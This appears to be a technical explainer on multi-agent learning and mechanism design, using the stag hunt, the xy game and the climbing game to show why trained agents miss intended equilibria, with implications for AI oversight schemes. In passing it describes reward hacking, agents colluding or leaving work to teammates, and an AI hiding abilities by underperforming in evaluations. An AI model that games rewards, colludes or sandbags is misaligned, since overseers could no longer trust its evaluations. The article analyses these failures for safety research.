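# When learning agents miss the outcome their rewards were designed to produce: safety implications and tests

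## From a reward scheme to an outcome: what has to go right

A reward scheme is a rule by which a designer turns the behaviour of one or more agents into rewards. In machine learning, the agents are programs, and training changes them so that they earn more reward. Reward schemes are useful when a designer can judge a result but cannot spell out how to produce it. They are harder to reason about when several agents learn together, because the behaviour that earns each agent the most reward then depends on what the others do. A designer can use game theory, the mathematics of such situations, to choose rewards under which each agent does best, given what the others do, by behaving as the designer wants. The intended outcome is the agents' joint behaviour when they all do so.

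A calculation of this kind finds a set of behaviours in which no agent would gain by changing its own. Trained agents, however, start from random or half-formed behaviour and adjust it a little after each reward, while the other agents do the same. They may reach the intended outcome, but they may also cycle through behaviours indefinitely, settle on a stable arrangement that is worse for everyone, or learn to collude or leave the work to a teammate. Proposals for overseeing advanced AI by having AI systems check one another depend on which of these happens.

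### Games with learning agents

In game theory, a game consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Computer scientists usually call the payoff a "reward", and Garrido-Merchán (2026) matches the vocabularies of economics and computer science term by term in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* An agent chooses its actions by a policy, which is a rule that may include chance. In modern systems, the policy is usually a trained neural network. An agent is a learner if its policy changes in response to the rewards it receives.

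Most of the definitions use one example, the stag hunt, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag or a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone and always gets 3 for it. Catching a stag takes both hunters. If both hunt it, each gets 4, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0. Each cell below gives the row hunter's payoff first.

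| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. Each hunter's best response is to match the other, because hunting stag with a stag hunter earns 4 rather than 3, and hunting hare when the other hunts hare earns 3 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Both hunters hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium. Both hunting hare is also one, even though each earns less, because a hunter who switches to stag alone drops from 3 to 0. So, as Garrido-Merchán insists, reporting that an algorithm "converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about how well the agents perform.

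The order of moves can change which equilibrium the agents reach. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first, anticipating the follower's best response. In the stag hunt, if one hunter visibly commits to stag, the other gets 4 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare, so both hunt stag, and hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. For trained systems, Garrido-Merchán interprets commitment as a difference in timing, in which the leader's policy changes slowly and the follower trains to convergence against each version of it. If both policies change at the same rate, neither agent is a leader, and the solution is generally different.

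Many learning rules guarantee only that an agent's average regret goes to zero as the rounds accumulate, which is weaker than reaching a Nash equilibrium. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing its best single fixed option throughout. Suppose a learner hunts hare for ten rounds while its partner hunts stag in eight of them. The learner earns 30 but would have earned 32 by hunting stag throughout, so its regret is 2, or 0.2 a round. If every agent uses a no-regret rule, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play that no agent would gain by leaving in advance for one fixed action. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, point out that agents can reach such patterns without an explicit signal, since a shared history of play can coordinate them.

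In the stag hunt, the set includes always hunting stag together, always hunting hare together, and mixtures of the two. If the hunters hunt stag together half the time and hare together the other half, each averages 3.5, whereas a hunter who always chose hare instead would average 3 and one who always chose stag would average 2. A no-regret guarantee therefore doesn't determine how often the hunters catch a stag. Players can even have no regret while missing an obvious gain. Garrido-Merchán describes two players of rock-paper-scissors who always show the same hand as each other, using each hand a third of the time. Neither has any regret, because no fixed hand would do better against that pattern, yet a player who switched to paper whenever rock was due would win every one of those rounds. Correlated equilibrium is stricter than coarse correlated equilibrium and rules out gains from such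 conditional switches.

### Choosing the rules

Mechanism design reverses the usual approach of game theory by starting from an outcome and looking for rules under which self-interested play produces it. Its founder, the economist Leonid Hurwicz, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, the field became widely applicable only when Hurwicz added incentive compatibility in 1972. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest or desired behaviour is each participant's best choice. Hurwicz required honesty to be the best choice whatever the other participants did. Much later work requires this only when the others are honest too, which is easier to arrange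 but leaves room for equilibria in which nobody is honest.

In machine learning, the reward function plays the part of the payment rule. Reward hacking, where an agent collects reward by a route the designer did not want, is a failure of incentive compatibility in Garrido-Merchán's dictionary. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. Such agents act as well as report, so the rules have to give them reason to be both honest and obedient, and have to deter them from combining a false report with a disobedient act. The designer is helped by the fact that an agent can hide an ability by underperforming in an evaluation but cannot fake an ability it lacks.

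Even so, an incentive-compatible design gives a designer only part of what the outcome requires. From rewards to behaviour in use there are five links:

1. The rewards express what the designer intends.
2. The intended outcome is an equilibrium of the game that the rewards create.
3. It is the only equilibrium, or else the one that learners select.
4. Training reaches it.
5. Behaviour stays there when the agents are in use.

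A developer who bases a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use) on incentives needs all five links to hold. The failures in later sections occur in links 3 to 5, where the rewards and the equilibrium analysis are right but the agents still reach a different outcome.

Classical mechanism design mostly addresses link 2, where a failure can be found by calculation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Either agent can gain 2 by defecting while the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium when the game is played once, and a designer who wants cooperation has to change the rewards.

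Link 3 is harder to check. Much of mechanism design relies on the revelation principle, a theorem stating that any outcome a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a mechanism in which participants report the truth. The Royal Swedish Academy calls the principle extremely useful but adds that it does not address the problem of multiple equilibria, since participants may end up in a worse one. Eric Maskin gave the first general answer in 1977 with implementation theory, the search for rules under which every equilibrium is good.

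The problem matters in practice because agents may prefer the unwanted equilibrium. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), workers report whether they are beginners or experts. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone claiming to be an expert, which the workers prefer. Bergemann and colleagues leave to future work the general requirement that every equilibrium be good, even when there are things the designer does not know. They do meet a version of it in one stylised example, in which a weak monitor sets a stronger agent's rewards and each has a single best choice, the one that serves the human. Thoma and colleagues, who train neural networks to design incentives, evaluate each design at one equilibrium, the most random one the game allows, arguing that a central designer can help the players coordinate. This makes the optimisation tractable, but whether independent learners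 would reach the same equilibrium is an empirical question.

Link 4 concerns whether learning agents reach the intended equilibrium. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) observes that classical economics assumes a known environment and fully rational participants, and that learning agents satisfy neither assumption. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) found that most published mechanisms had either no results on whether participants who adjust by trial and error reach the equilibrium, or results for only a narrow set of adjustment rules. Even a game with a single, excellent equilibrium is poorly designed if training cycles around that equilibrium without reaching it. Link 5 concerns deployment, where agents meet new partners to whom their trained policies may not be best responses.

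### Two neighbouring failures

Discussions of AI safety often describe two other ways a trained system can fail that are easy to confuse with these. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes one of them, goal misspecification, as a training objective that does not accurately capture what the designer wants. This is a break in link 1, and the agents may do harm even if they play the resulting game perfectly.

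Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a system keeping its abilities in a new situation but using them to pursue an unintended goal that fit the training situations equally well. In the paper's leading example, an agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert partner visits the spheres in that order, and the agent learns to follow it, although following is never itself rewarded. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed, skilfully avoiding obstacles, while its reward became increasingly negative, even though it could observe the penalties.

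Two learners who settle on hare fit neither description. The rewards rank the outcomes correctly, since both hunters get more when they hunt stag together. The failure is already present in training, where each learner is doing the best it can against its partner. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering protective shields after the monsters had gone, when it should have been gathering apples. Longer training episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem. A similar remedy would not help here, because more varied experience with hare-hunting partners would only reinforce a learner's choice of hare. The designer could make stag the best response to any partner by raising the reward for a lone stag hunter above 3, but that would reward hunts that catch nothing.

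The border is less clear at link 5. The sphere-visiting agent went wrong because its partner changed, and one can describe that equally well as a misgeneralised goal or as behaviour that worked with one partner and failed with another. The first description directs attention to what the agent learned to pursue, and the second to which partners it met in training.

### What the stag hunt leaves undecided

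The equilibrium analysis of the stag hunt is complete and correct, but it does not predict what two learners will do. Let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns 4*p* on average and hunting hare earns 3, so hunting stag is better only if *p* is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the two actions earn the same, which gives a third Nash equilibrium in which both hunters randomise. This equilibrium is unstable, because the slightest change in either hunter's habits makes one action better than the other.

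Two learners begin by choosing stag or hare with equal probability. Stag earns each of them 2 on average and hare earns 3. Both shift a little towards hare, which lowers the partner's return on stag and makes the next shift larger. They end at hare, though neither made a mistake at any step. If both had begun by choosing stag four times in five, stag would have earned 3.2 on average, and the same process with the same rewards would have led them to stag. Game theorists call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium here. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) intuitively describes the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric game as the one with the larger basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it.

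The learning rule matters as well as the starting point. In a two-stage stag hunt from *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents under one rule mostly chose whatever was currently most rewarding, with occasional random departures, and settled on hare as the randomness shrank. The paper's theory predicts that another rule, designed to seek outcomes that are good for everybody, selects stag under identical rewards. Changing a single setting within one algorithm can have a similar effect. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how strongly agents avoid risk in a more forgiving game, where hare yields 2 and stag is the better choice if the partner is more likely than not to hunt it too. The more risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, and the less risk-averse ones reached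 stag, with returns near 60. Disturbing the partner's behaviour afterwards greatly reduced the stag hunters' returns but had very little effect on the hare hunters', so the agents that had passed link 4 were the most exposed at link 5.

How far this applies to language models is uncertain. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies these models in coordination games, treats the classical theory as a useful reference point but not as proof of how the models adjust to one another. Even for simple learners, *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) reports limited understanding of how an algorithm's design influences which equilibrium it selects.

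Designers can sometimes prove that links 3 and 4 hold. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) constructs a mechanism in which agents report on one another and can challenge false reports. A challenge pays only when the report is false, and an agent whose report is challenged pays a penalty larger than any possible gain from lying. Under these rules, every correlated equilibrium produces the intended outcome. Agents that learn by regret matching, which favours actions that would have paid better in the past, approach the set of correlated equilibria and therefore the intended outcome. In a simulation, a buyer and seller converged as the theorem predicts. Sinha and Anastasopoulos design a resource-sharing scheme that has a single Nash equilibrium, and set its taxes so that each round of best responses brings the agents closer to that equilibrium. The agents then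 converge under a whole family of learning rules, including replying to the partner's last move and replying to the average of past moves.

Both guarantees, however, depend on strict conditions. In the mechanism of Banerjee and colleagues, all the agents must know the true state, and the designer must be able to impose the penalties. The guarantee also excludes learners that meet only the weaker no-regret standard, because the set of coarse correlated equilibria may include outcomes other than the intended one. Sinha and Anastasopoulos require smooth preferences whose curvature stays within known bounds. Neither proof covers large neural networks that adjust to one another on tasks whose payoffs nobody can list in full.

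## Training that never settles

The two stag hunters at least settle on a stable outcome, even if it is the worse one of both hunting hare. Agents with opposed interests may never settle, because each agent's improvement changes the other's best strategy. Many proposals for overseeing AI create this opposition by training one system to catch another's errors. The resulting training could cycle, which is the fear behind the concern that AI debaters will swing between honest and dishonest strategies.

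### The game *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*

One player chooses a number *x* and wants the product *xy* to be as small as possible. The other chooses *y* and wants it to be as large as possible. The only Nash equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, where neither player can change the product alone. Suppose both learn by gradient steps, the standard way to train neural networks. Each moves its own number a little in the direction that improves its payoff, treating the other's number as fixed. The slope of *xy* is *y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction, so with step size η the new values are

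*x*′ = *x* − η*y* and *y*′ = *y* + η*x*.

Squaring and adding these makes the terms −2η*xy* and +2η*xy* cancel, which leaves

*x*′² + *y*′² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²).

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is more than 1 for any step size η. With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as they started. They circle the equilibrium roughly once every 63 steps and end each lap about 37% further out. With η = 0.01 they drift outwards by only 3% a lap, but a lap takes ten times as many steps. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the number the first has just chosen, they stay on an ellipse without converging to the equilibrium.

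Each step improves a player's payoff against the other's current number, so neither player is making a mistake. But the push on *x* depends only on *y*, and the push on *y* only on *x*, so nothing pulls either number back towards zero. A single learner improving a single objective can't go round in circles like this, because the objective would have to keep rising and yet return to its starting value. Two learners with different objectives can, because they share no quantity that has to rise with every step.

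### What the theory rules out

Better learning rules solve this game. Whether one rule could reach equilibrium in every game is a much older question, and the answer depends on what the rule is allowed to use.

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Agents that each learn from their own reward fit this description. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule reaches the Nash equilibrium of every game, even among nearly identical games that each have only one equilibrium. The proof does not assume that agents try to improve their payoffs.

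One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, who each choose between two actions and want to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can move the equilibrium so that player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest at 0.51 in the altered game. Because player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest at 0.51 in the original game when the others are at 0.5. Nothing pulls it back to 0.5, just as nothing pulls *x* back to zero. The same holds for the other two players. Without that pull, a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium can't shrink in volume, so learning can't bring them all to it.

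The theorem covers only smooth, deterministic rules that run in continuous time and respond to the current state alone. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in two-player potential games, where a single function tracks every gain an agent can make by changing its own behaviour. In both, an agent's own payoffs carry information about the other's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in general. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), they showed that random experimentation and recall of the last two rounds are enough to reach an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, wherever one exists. But these rules work by searching, which is feasible with a handful of actions and hard to imagine for neural networks. A developer who trains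 all the agents has a more practical option, because they know all the rewards and so need not keep the learning uncoupled.

Even full knowledge of everyone's payoffs doesn't guarantee that learning settles at an equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers all learning rules that are continuous, deterministic and memoryless, whatever information they use. It applies them to a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all possible policies has none, a theorem of topology implies that no such rule can bring players to the loop from every starting point and keep them there. From some starting points the players must cycle, settle somewhere that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached. The result extends to approximate equilibria, in which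 no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing policy alone. It holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, and for a range of similar games.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the version for exact equilibria depends heavily on two conditions. The game is degenerate, meaning that it relies on exact ties between payoffs, and the theorem requires a strong form of convergence to the entire loop. If either condition is dropped, a trivial rule succeeds by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving every player straight towards it.

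That rule is useless as a model of learning, because somebody has to find the equilibrium first. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Even the rule's first step is hard to compute, because it points along a line that contains the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy, so anyone who could compute the step efficiently could solve the whole problem efficiently. They conjecture that something similar is true of every rule that reaches equilibrium in all games. This remains unproven, since a rule with easily computed steps might need an astronomical number of them. They did prove, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no rule with easily computed steps can also have an easily computed measure of progress,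 a number that moves steadily in one direction until the players reach equilibrium. There is therefore little reason to expect a general-purpose counterpart of the loss curve that engineers watch when training a single network.

All these results are worst-case, so they rule out a universal guarantee but don't show that a particular oversight game will cycle. For zero-sum games, both efficient algorithms and convergent learning rules exist. The developer has to show that the game at hand belongs to a favourable class or that training settled.

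### Average play and the final policy

No-regret learning avoids the impossibility results because it guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average policy also approaches a Nash equilibrium. Neither guarantee applies to the agents' policies at any given moment. As Milionis and colleagues observe, play can diverge, repeat or be chaotic even when strong guarantees about averages hold.

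Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical example using multiplicative weights, a no-regret rule that gives more probability to actions with higher accumulated payoffs. Two copies played rock-paper-scissors against each other, starting near the equilibrium of choosing each hand a third of the time. After 2,000 steps, their Kullback-Leibler divergence from it had grown from 0.036 to 1.202, and the first player's probability of rock had dropped from 0.4 to 0.138. The average over all the steps still converges. The contrast between average and step-by-step play is starker in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Under fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the other's past frequencies, heads had come up 50.25% of the time after 20,000 steps. But at every step each player had a fixed choice, which an opponent who knew it could always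 beat.

This can be hard to see in the usual training curves. When two policies rotate together, each one's success against the other stays about the same, so the reward curves look flat, as they would if training had converged.

Developers normally deploy the final policy, which the guarantee does not cover. They can instead deploy the average policy, either by saving many versions and drawing one at random for each task, or by training another network to imitate the whole history of play, as neural fictitious self-play does. Averaging the networks' parameters is not a substitute, because the resulting network may not behave like the average of the original policies.

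Outside zero-sum games, the guarantee has a further limit because it applies only to the agents' joint play. Suppose two stag hunters spend half of training both hunting stag and half both hunting hare, for an average of 3.5 each. If the developer then draws a saved version of each hunter independently, one will hunt stag while the other hunts hare in half the hunts, and the average will fall to 2.5, less than either would get by always hunting hare. To keep the average of 3.5, the developer would have to draw both versions from the same moment in training. The average of joint play is also not always what the designer wanted. For example, some no-regret agents keep reporting falsely under rules meant to reward honesty.

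### Remedies and their costs

The most direct cure for rotation is to look ahead. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure the slopes at the point they reach, then go back and take the real step using those slopes. In the *xy* game the update for *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − η²)*x* − η*y*,

and the new term −η²*x* is the pull towards zero that was missing. With η = 0.1 each step now multiplies the distance by about 0.99504, so that 1,000 steps bring the players about 145 times closer. The method needs two slope measurements per step. Optimistic methods get a similar effect by reusing the slope from the step before, at the cost of storing it.

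These methods have proofs of convergence for zero-sum games and for monotone games, in which the pull towards equilibrium outweighs the rotation, but not for games in general. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) notes that, even in zero-sum games, the final policy under optimistic multiplicative weights does not always converge, although it does under certain conditions. It also cites bounds showing that, in the worst case, the final policy's error under extragradient and optimistic gradient methods shrinks no faster than 1/√*T* after *T* steps.

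Training settles more slowly when agents see only the rewards of the actions they take, as is normal in reinforcement learning. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that in two-player zero-sum games, no learning rule can then guarantee that the final policy's expected error falls faster than *T* to the power −1/3, where *T* is the number of rounds. The usual limit is −1/2. At these limits, cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times. Progress is slower because a player learns most about the game when play is far from equilibrium, and converging policies produce less and less of that play.

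Another common remedy is to let one agent learn much faster than the other, so that the slow learner becomes a Stackelberg leader. This does not help in the *xy* game. With step sizes η₁ and η₂, the players still spiral outwards at a long-run rate of √(1 + η₁η₂) per step, because the fast player has no best response to settle on. Against any positive *x*, its payoff keeps rising as *y* grows. Separating the speeds does help in a game such as −*x*² + 2*xy* − *y*²/2, where the player choosing *y* has a single best response, 2*x*. If both players use a step size of 0.01, they spiral away from zero, but if the second player's step size is raised to 0.1, they converge to it. This point is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since the first player would gain by moving away if *y* were held at zero. A developer who separates the learning speeds therefore changes which outcome training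 approaches, and has to run many updates of the fast agent for each update of the slow one.

Developers can also train each agent against a pool of saved opponents rather than only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained only against a partner that currently plays mostly rock will drift towards paper, whereas one trained against all the partner's past versions has less reason to favour any move. Fictitious play is an idealised form of this method. Its average strategies converge in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, but may cycle in other games. Keeping a pool takes storage and computation, and in zero-sum games the convergence guarantee applies to the average strategy, not to the newest agent in the pool.

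Entropy regularisation changes the rewards by giving each agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, weighted by a number called the temperature. The bonus pulls the agents towards the middle, as a small penalty for straying from zero would in the *xy* game, and if it is strong enough, the game has only one equilibrium. But the agents are then solving a slightly different game. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which two agents earn 1 if both choose *L*, 0.7 if both choose *R*, and nothing if they differ. Without the bonus there are three equilibria. Above a temperature of about 0.261 only one is left, and it favours *L*. At that temperature the agents choose *L* about 97% of the time and earn about 0.95. At 0.425, where a simpler general proof guarantees a single equilibrium, they choose *L* only 85% of the time and earn about 0.75.

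However, a unique equilibrium may not be the intended one. In the stag hunt, the same calculation gives a single equilibrium at temperatures above about 0.28, and just above that level both hunters almost always hunt hare. This is because the bonus favours whichever action is better against a partner who chooses at random, which here is hunting hare. So regularisation can make training converge reliably to the outcome the designer was trying to avoid.

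### Coordinating language models

Xie and colleagues applied entropy regularisation to teams of language models, which often do no better than one strong model given several attempts. Their explanation is that a team can divide its work in several ways, each sensible if everyone follows it, and that nothing in the usual designs determines which one the models adopt. Training then oscillates between these conventions or drifts across them. In their theory, a single equilibrium is guaranteed when the lowest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' choices affect one another's incentives. The difference between the two is the uniqueness margin.

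The researchers tested the mechanism on a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B played together. The researchers froze the language models and trained only a small network for each, of about 12 million parameters, to select high-level actions and text-generation settings. They ran five random seeds per condition. In the debate-style condition, the models exchanged messages over three rounds. Debate here is a way of working together, not the oversight scheme of the same name.

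| Training rule | Mean score | Estimated uniqueness margin |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, temperature varies by agent and situation (default) | 18.7 | 0.074 |
| Entropy bonus, one temperature throughout | 17.1 | 0.052 |
| Default with temperatures divided by four | 16.1 | 0.032 |
| Debate-style messages | 15.8 | not given |
| Default with temperatures multiplied by four | 15.4 | 0.118 |
| No entropy bonus | 14.3 | below zero |

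Without the bonus, performance levelled off but kept oscillating, as the theory predicts for agents that switch between equilibria. The debate-style agents did settle, but on a more random and less successful policy. Quadrupling the temperatures gave the largest margin but one of the lowest scores, so tuning for stability alone would have made the system perform worse.

The scores are better evidence than the margins. The lowest temperature in the paper's default schedule is 0.01, and subtracting an interaction strength of zero or more from that cannot give 0.074. Either these runs used other temperatures or the estimate measures something different from the quantity in the theorem. For larger tasks, estimating the interaction strength through a full language model took too much computation, so the researchers relied on indirect signs of stability, such as how far the models' policies drifted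 during training. They acknowledge that low drift is necessary but not sufficient for the uniqueness condition.

The gains on those tasks were also smaller than the headline figure suggests. The version with frozen models beat the best comparable baseline by an average of 4.3 percentage points across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, but it had eight attempts at each problem and kept the best combined answer. With a single attempt, a three-model team averaged 79.8% with learned coordination and 78.5% with fixed settings, a difference of 1.3 points. On planning tasks with many constraints, the teams that failed had usually converged on a consistent but inferior convention, such as producing plans that satisfied common sense but broke the task's hard requirements.

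## Teams with a shared reward: inferior conventions and idle members

The language-model teams that settled on faulty planning conventions had no conflict of interest, because every member received the same reward. Designers often choose a shared reward so that no agent can gain at another's expense. It also guarantees that the best joint behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, because no other outcome gives any agent a higher reward. But the agents may still settle on a worse equilibrium, and a member that contributes nothing receives the same reward as the rest. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a team as a single planner who chooses everyone's actions gives the correct optimal value, but leaves out how agents who choose separately would coordinate to reach it.

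### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced a small game that illustrates the problem. Two agents each choose *a*, *b* or *c* without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the resulting cell.

| | Partner chooses *a* | Partner chooses *b* | Partner chooses *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose *a* | 11 | −30 | 0 |
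| Choose *b* | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Choose *c* | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents do best if both choose *a*. But reinforcement learners usually begin by exploring at random. Against a partner choosing at random, the row player averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 for *a*, −5.67 for *b* and 1.67 for *c*. The column player also does best with *c*, so both learn to choose it and earn 5. This is not an equilibrium, because the row player can get 6 by switching to *b*. Once it does, the column player can get 7 by switching to *b* too. They then stay at *b*, because an agent that tried *a* alone would drop from 7 to −30.

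Small amounts of exploration will not move agents that have settled on *b* to *a*. If the partner chooses *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise, *a* earns 41*p* − 30 on average and *b* earns 7 − 37*p*, so *a* is better only when *p* is above 0.47.

The option of playing *c* leads the agents to the wrong equilibrium, even though neither ends up using it. Without *c*, *a* would average −9.5 against a random partner and *b* would average −11.5, so the same learners would converge on *a* and earn 11. A designer who gives agents a safe fallback action can therefore change which equilibrium they reach, even if they later stop using that action.

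This effect is called relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) explains that it arises when agents judge an action by its average result over arbitrary choices by the partner. An action that works tolerably whatever the partner does then looks better than one that works very well only when the partner makes the right choice. In a related game with an adjustable penalty for miscoordination, Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made learners less likely to reach the best outcome.

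Claus and Boutilier argued that if exploration declines suitably, the learners almost surely reach some equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. Giving the agents more information hardly helped. Some learners observed their partner's actions and estimated a value for every cell of the table. But they still had to choose without knowing what the partner would do, so they weighted the cells by the partner's past behaviour and arrived at much the same averages as learners that didn't observe the partner's actions. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a critic, a network used in training to estimate how good an agent's behaviour is. In the climbing game, a critic with access to both agents' actions gives each agent the same expected learning signal as one with access only to that agent's own actions.

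Learners do sometimes reach 11. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran 500 trials of several learning rules, tuning exploration for each. Ordinary Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each of its actions earns, reached the best outcome in 16% of trials. The table compares it with three modified rules, and a dash marks untested combinations.

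| Learning rule | Fixed rewards | Joint *b* pays 14 or 0 at random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | – | – |
| Optimistic: ignores disappointing rewards | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic: learns more slowly from disappointing rewards | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ: considers how often an action earns its best reward | 100% | 100% | 58% |

An optimistic agent rates each action by the best reward it has ever produced, so *a* gets 11 and *b* gets 7. This works when low rewards come only from a partner's mismatched action. If both agents choosing *b* instead yields 14 or 0 with equal chance, the average is still 7, but the optimistic agent rates *b* at 14 and prefers it to *a*. It makes this mistake because it can't tell whether a low reward came from poor coordination or chance. Even rules that handle some randomness needed careful setup. Matignon and colleagues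 found that changing one exploration setting could make a successful experiment with ordinary Q-learning fail.

Neural networks have the same problem. On a repeated climbing game, the optimistic method in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) averaged a return of 275, against 150 to 175 for three other methods. Over 25 rounds, 275 would be 11 per round, and 150 to 175 would be 6 to 7. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) found relative overgeneralisation in methods that learn the value of actions and in methods that adjust the policy directly. They overcame severe cases by first training agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transferring what the agents had learned to the original task.

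Letting agents see one another's choices can also help. Palmer and colleagues built a firefighting game that has the payoff structure of the climbing game and gives each agent one irrevocable decision. Existing methods mostly reached the better outcomes when agents could watch each other decide, but converged on inferior ones when they could not. A new method that discarded episodes with rewards outside an expected range consistently reached the best outcome in both settings.

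### Which equilibrium noisy learners select

When a game has several equilibria, random exploration can eventually move learners from one to another, and some equilibria are easier to leave than others. Game theorists measure this with risk dominance. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) gives Harsanyi and Selten's standard definition, which multiplies the losses that each of the two players would suffer if they alone left an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, a hunter loses 1 by being the only one to leave joint stag and 3 by being the only one to leave joint hare. The products are 1 and 9, so joint hare is risk-dominant.

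*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* cites a 1993 result by Kandori and colleagues for large populations playing games with two actions. If players rarely make mistakes, the population settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when another equilibrium gives everyone a higher reward. Suppose 100 hunters usually choose the best response to what the others are doing. If all hunt hare, stag becomes the better choice only after about 75 switch by mistake at the same time. If all hunt stag, about 25 simultaneous mistakes make hare the better choice. When mistakes are rare, 75 at once is so much less likely than 25 that the hunters spend nearly all their time hunting hare.

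Sharing rewards can reverse this. If each hunter receives the sum of both payoffs, each gets 8 for joint stag, 6 for joint hare and 3 for a mismatch. A hunter who switches alone now loses 5 from joint stag and 3 from joint hare, so stag is risk-dominant. Risk dominance does not explain why learners miss the best outcome in the climbing game, because that outcome is also risk-dominant when only *a* and *b* are compared, with losses of 41 and 37. The learners' early preference for *c* leads them to *b* instead.

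With enough time and the right kind of noise, a team with a shared reward would reach the best outcome. In log-linear learning, agents revise their choices one at a time, and a choice is exponentially less likely the more reward it gives up. This rule led two stag hunters to hare when their rewards differed. When the reward is shared, the long-run share of time spent at each joint action is proportional to exp(*reward*/τ), where τ is the amount of noise. As τ shrinks, the team spends almost all its time at the best outcome.

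Agents can take a very long time to leave an inferior convention. To get from 7 to 11 in the climbing game, one agent must first lower the shared reward from 7 to 6, and the other must then lower it from 6 to 0. These losses total 7, so the agents need on the order of exp(7/τ) revisions, which is about 1,100 when τ is 1 and about 1.4 trillion when τ is 0.25. A theorem about long-run selection can therefore be correct without predicting where a training run ends.

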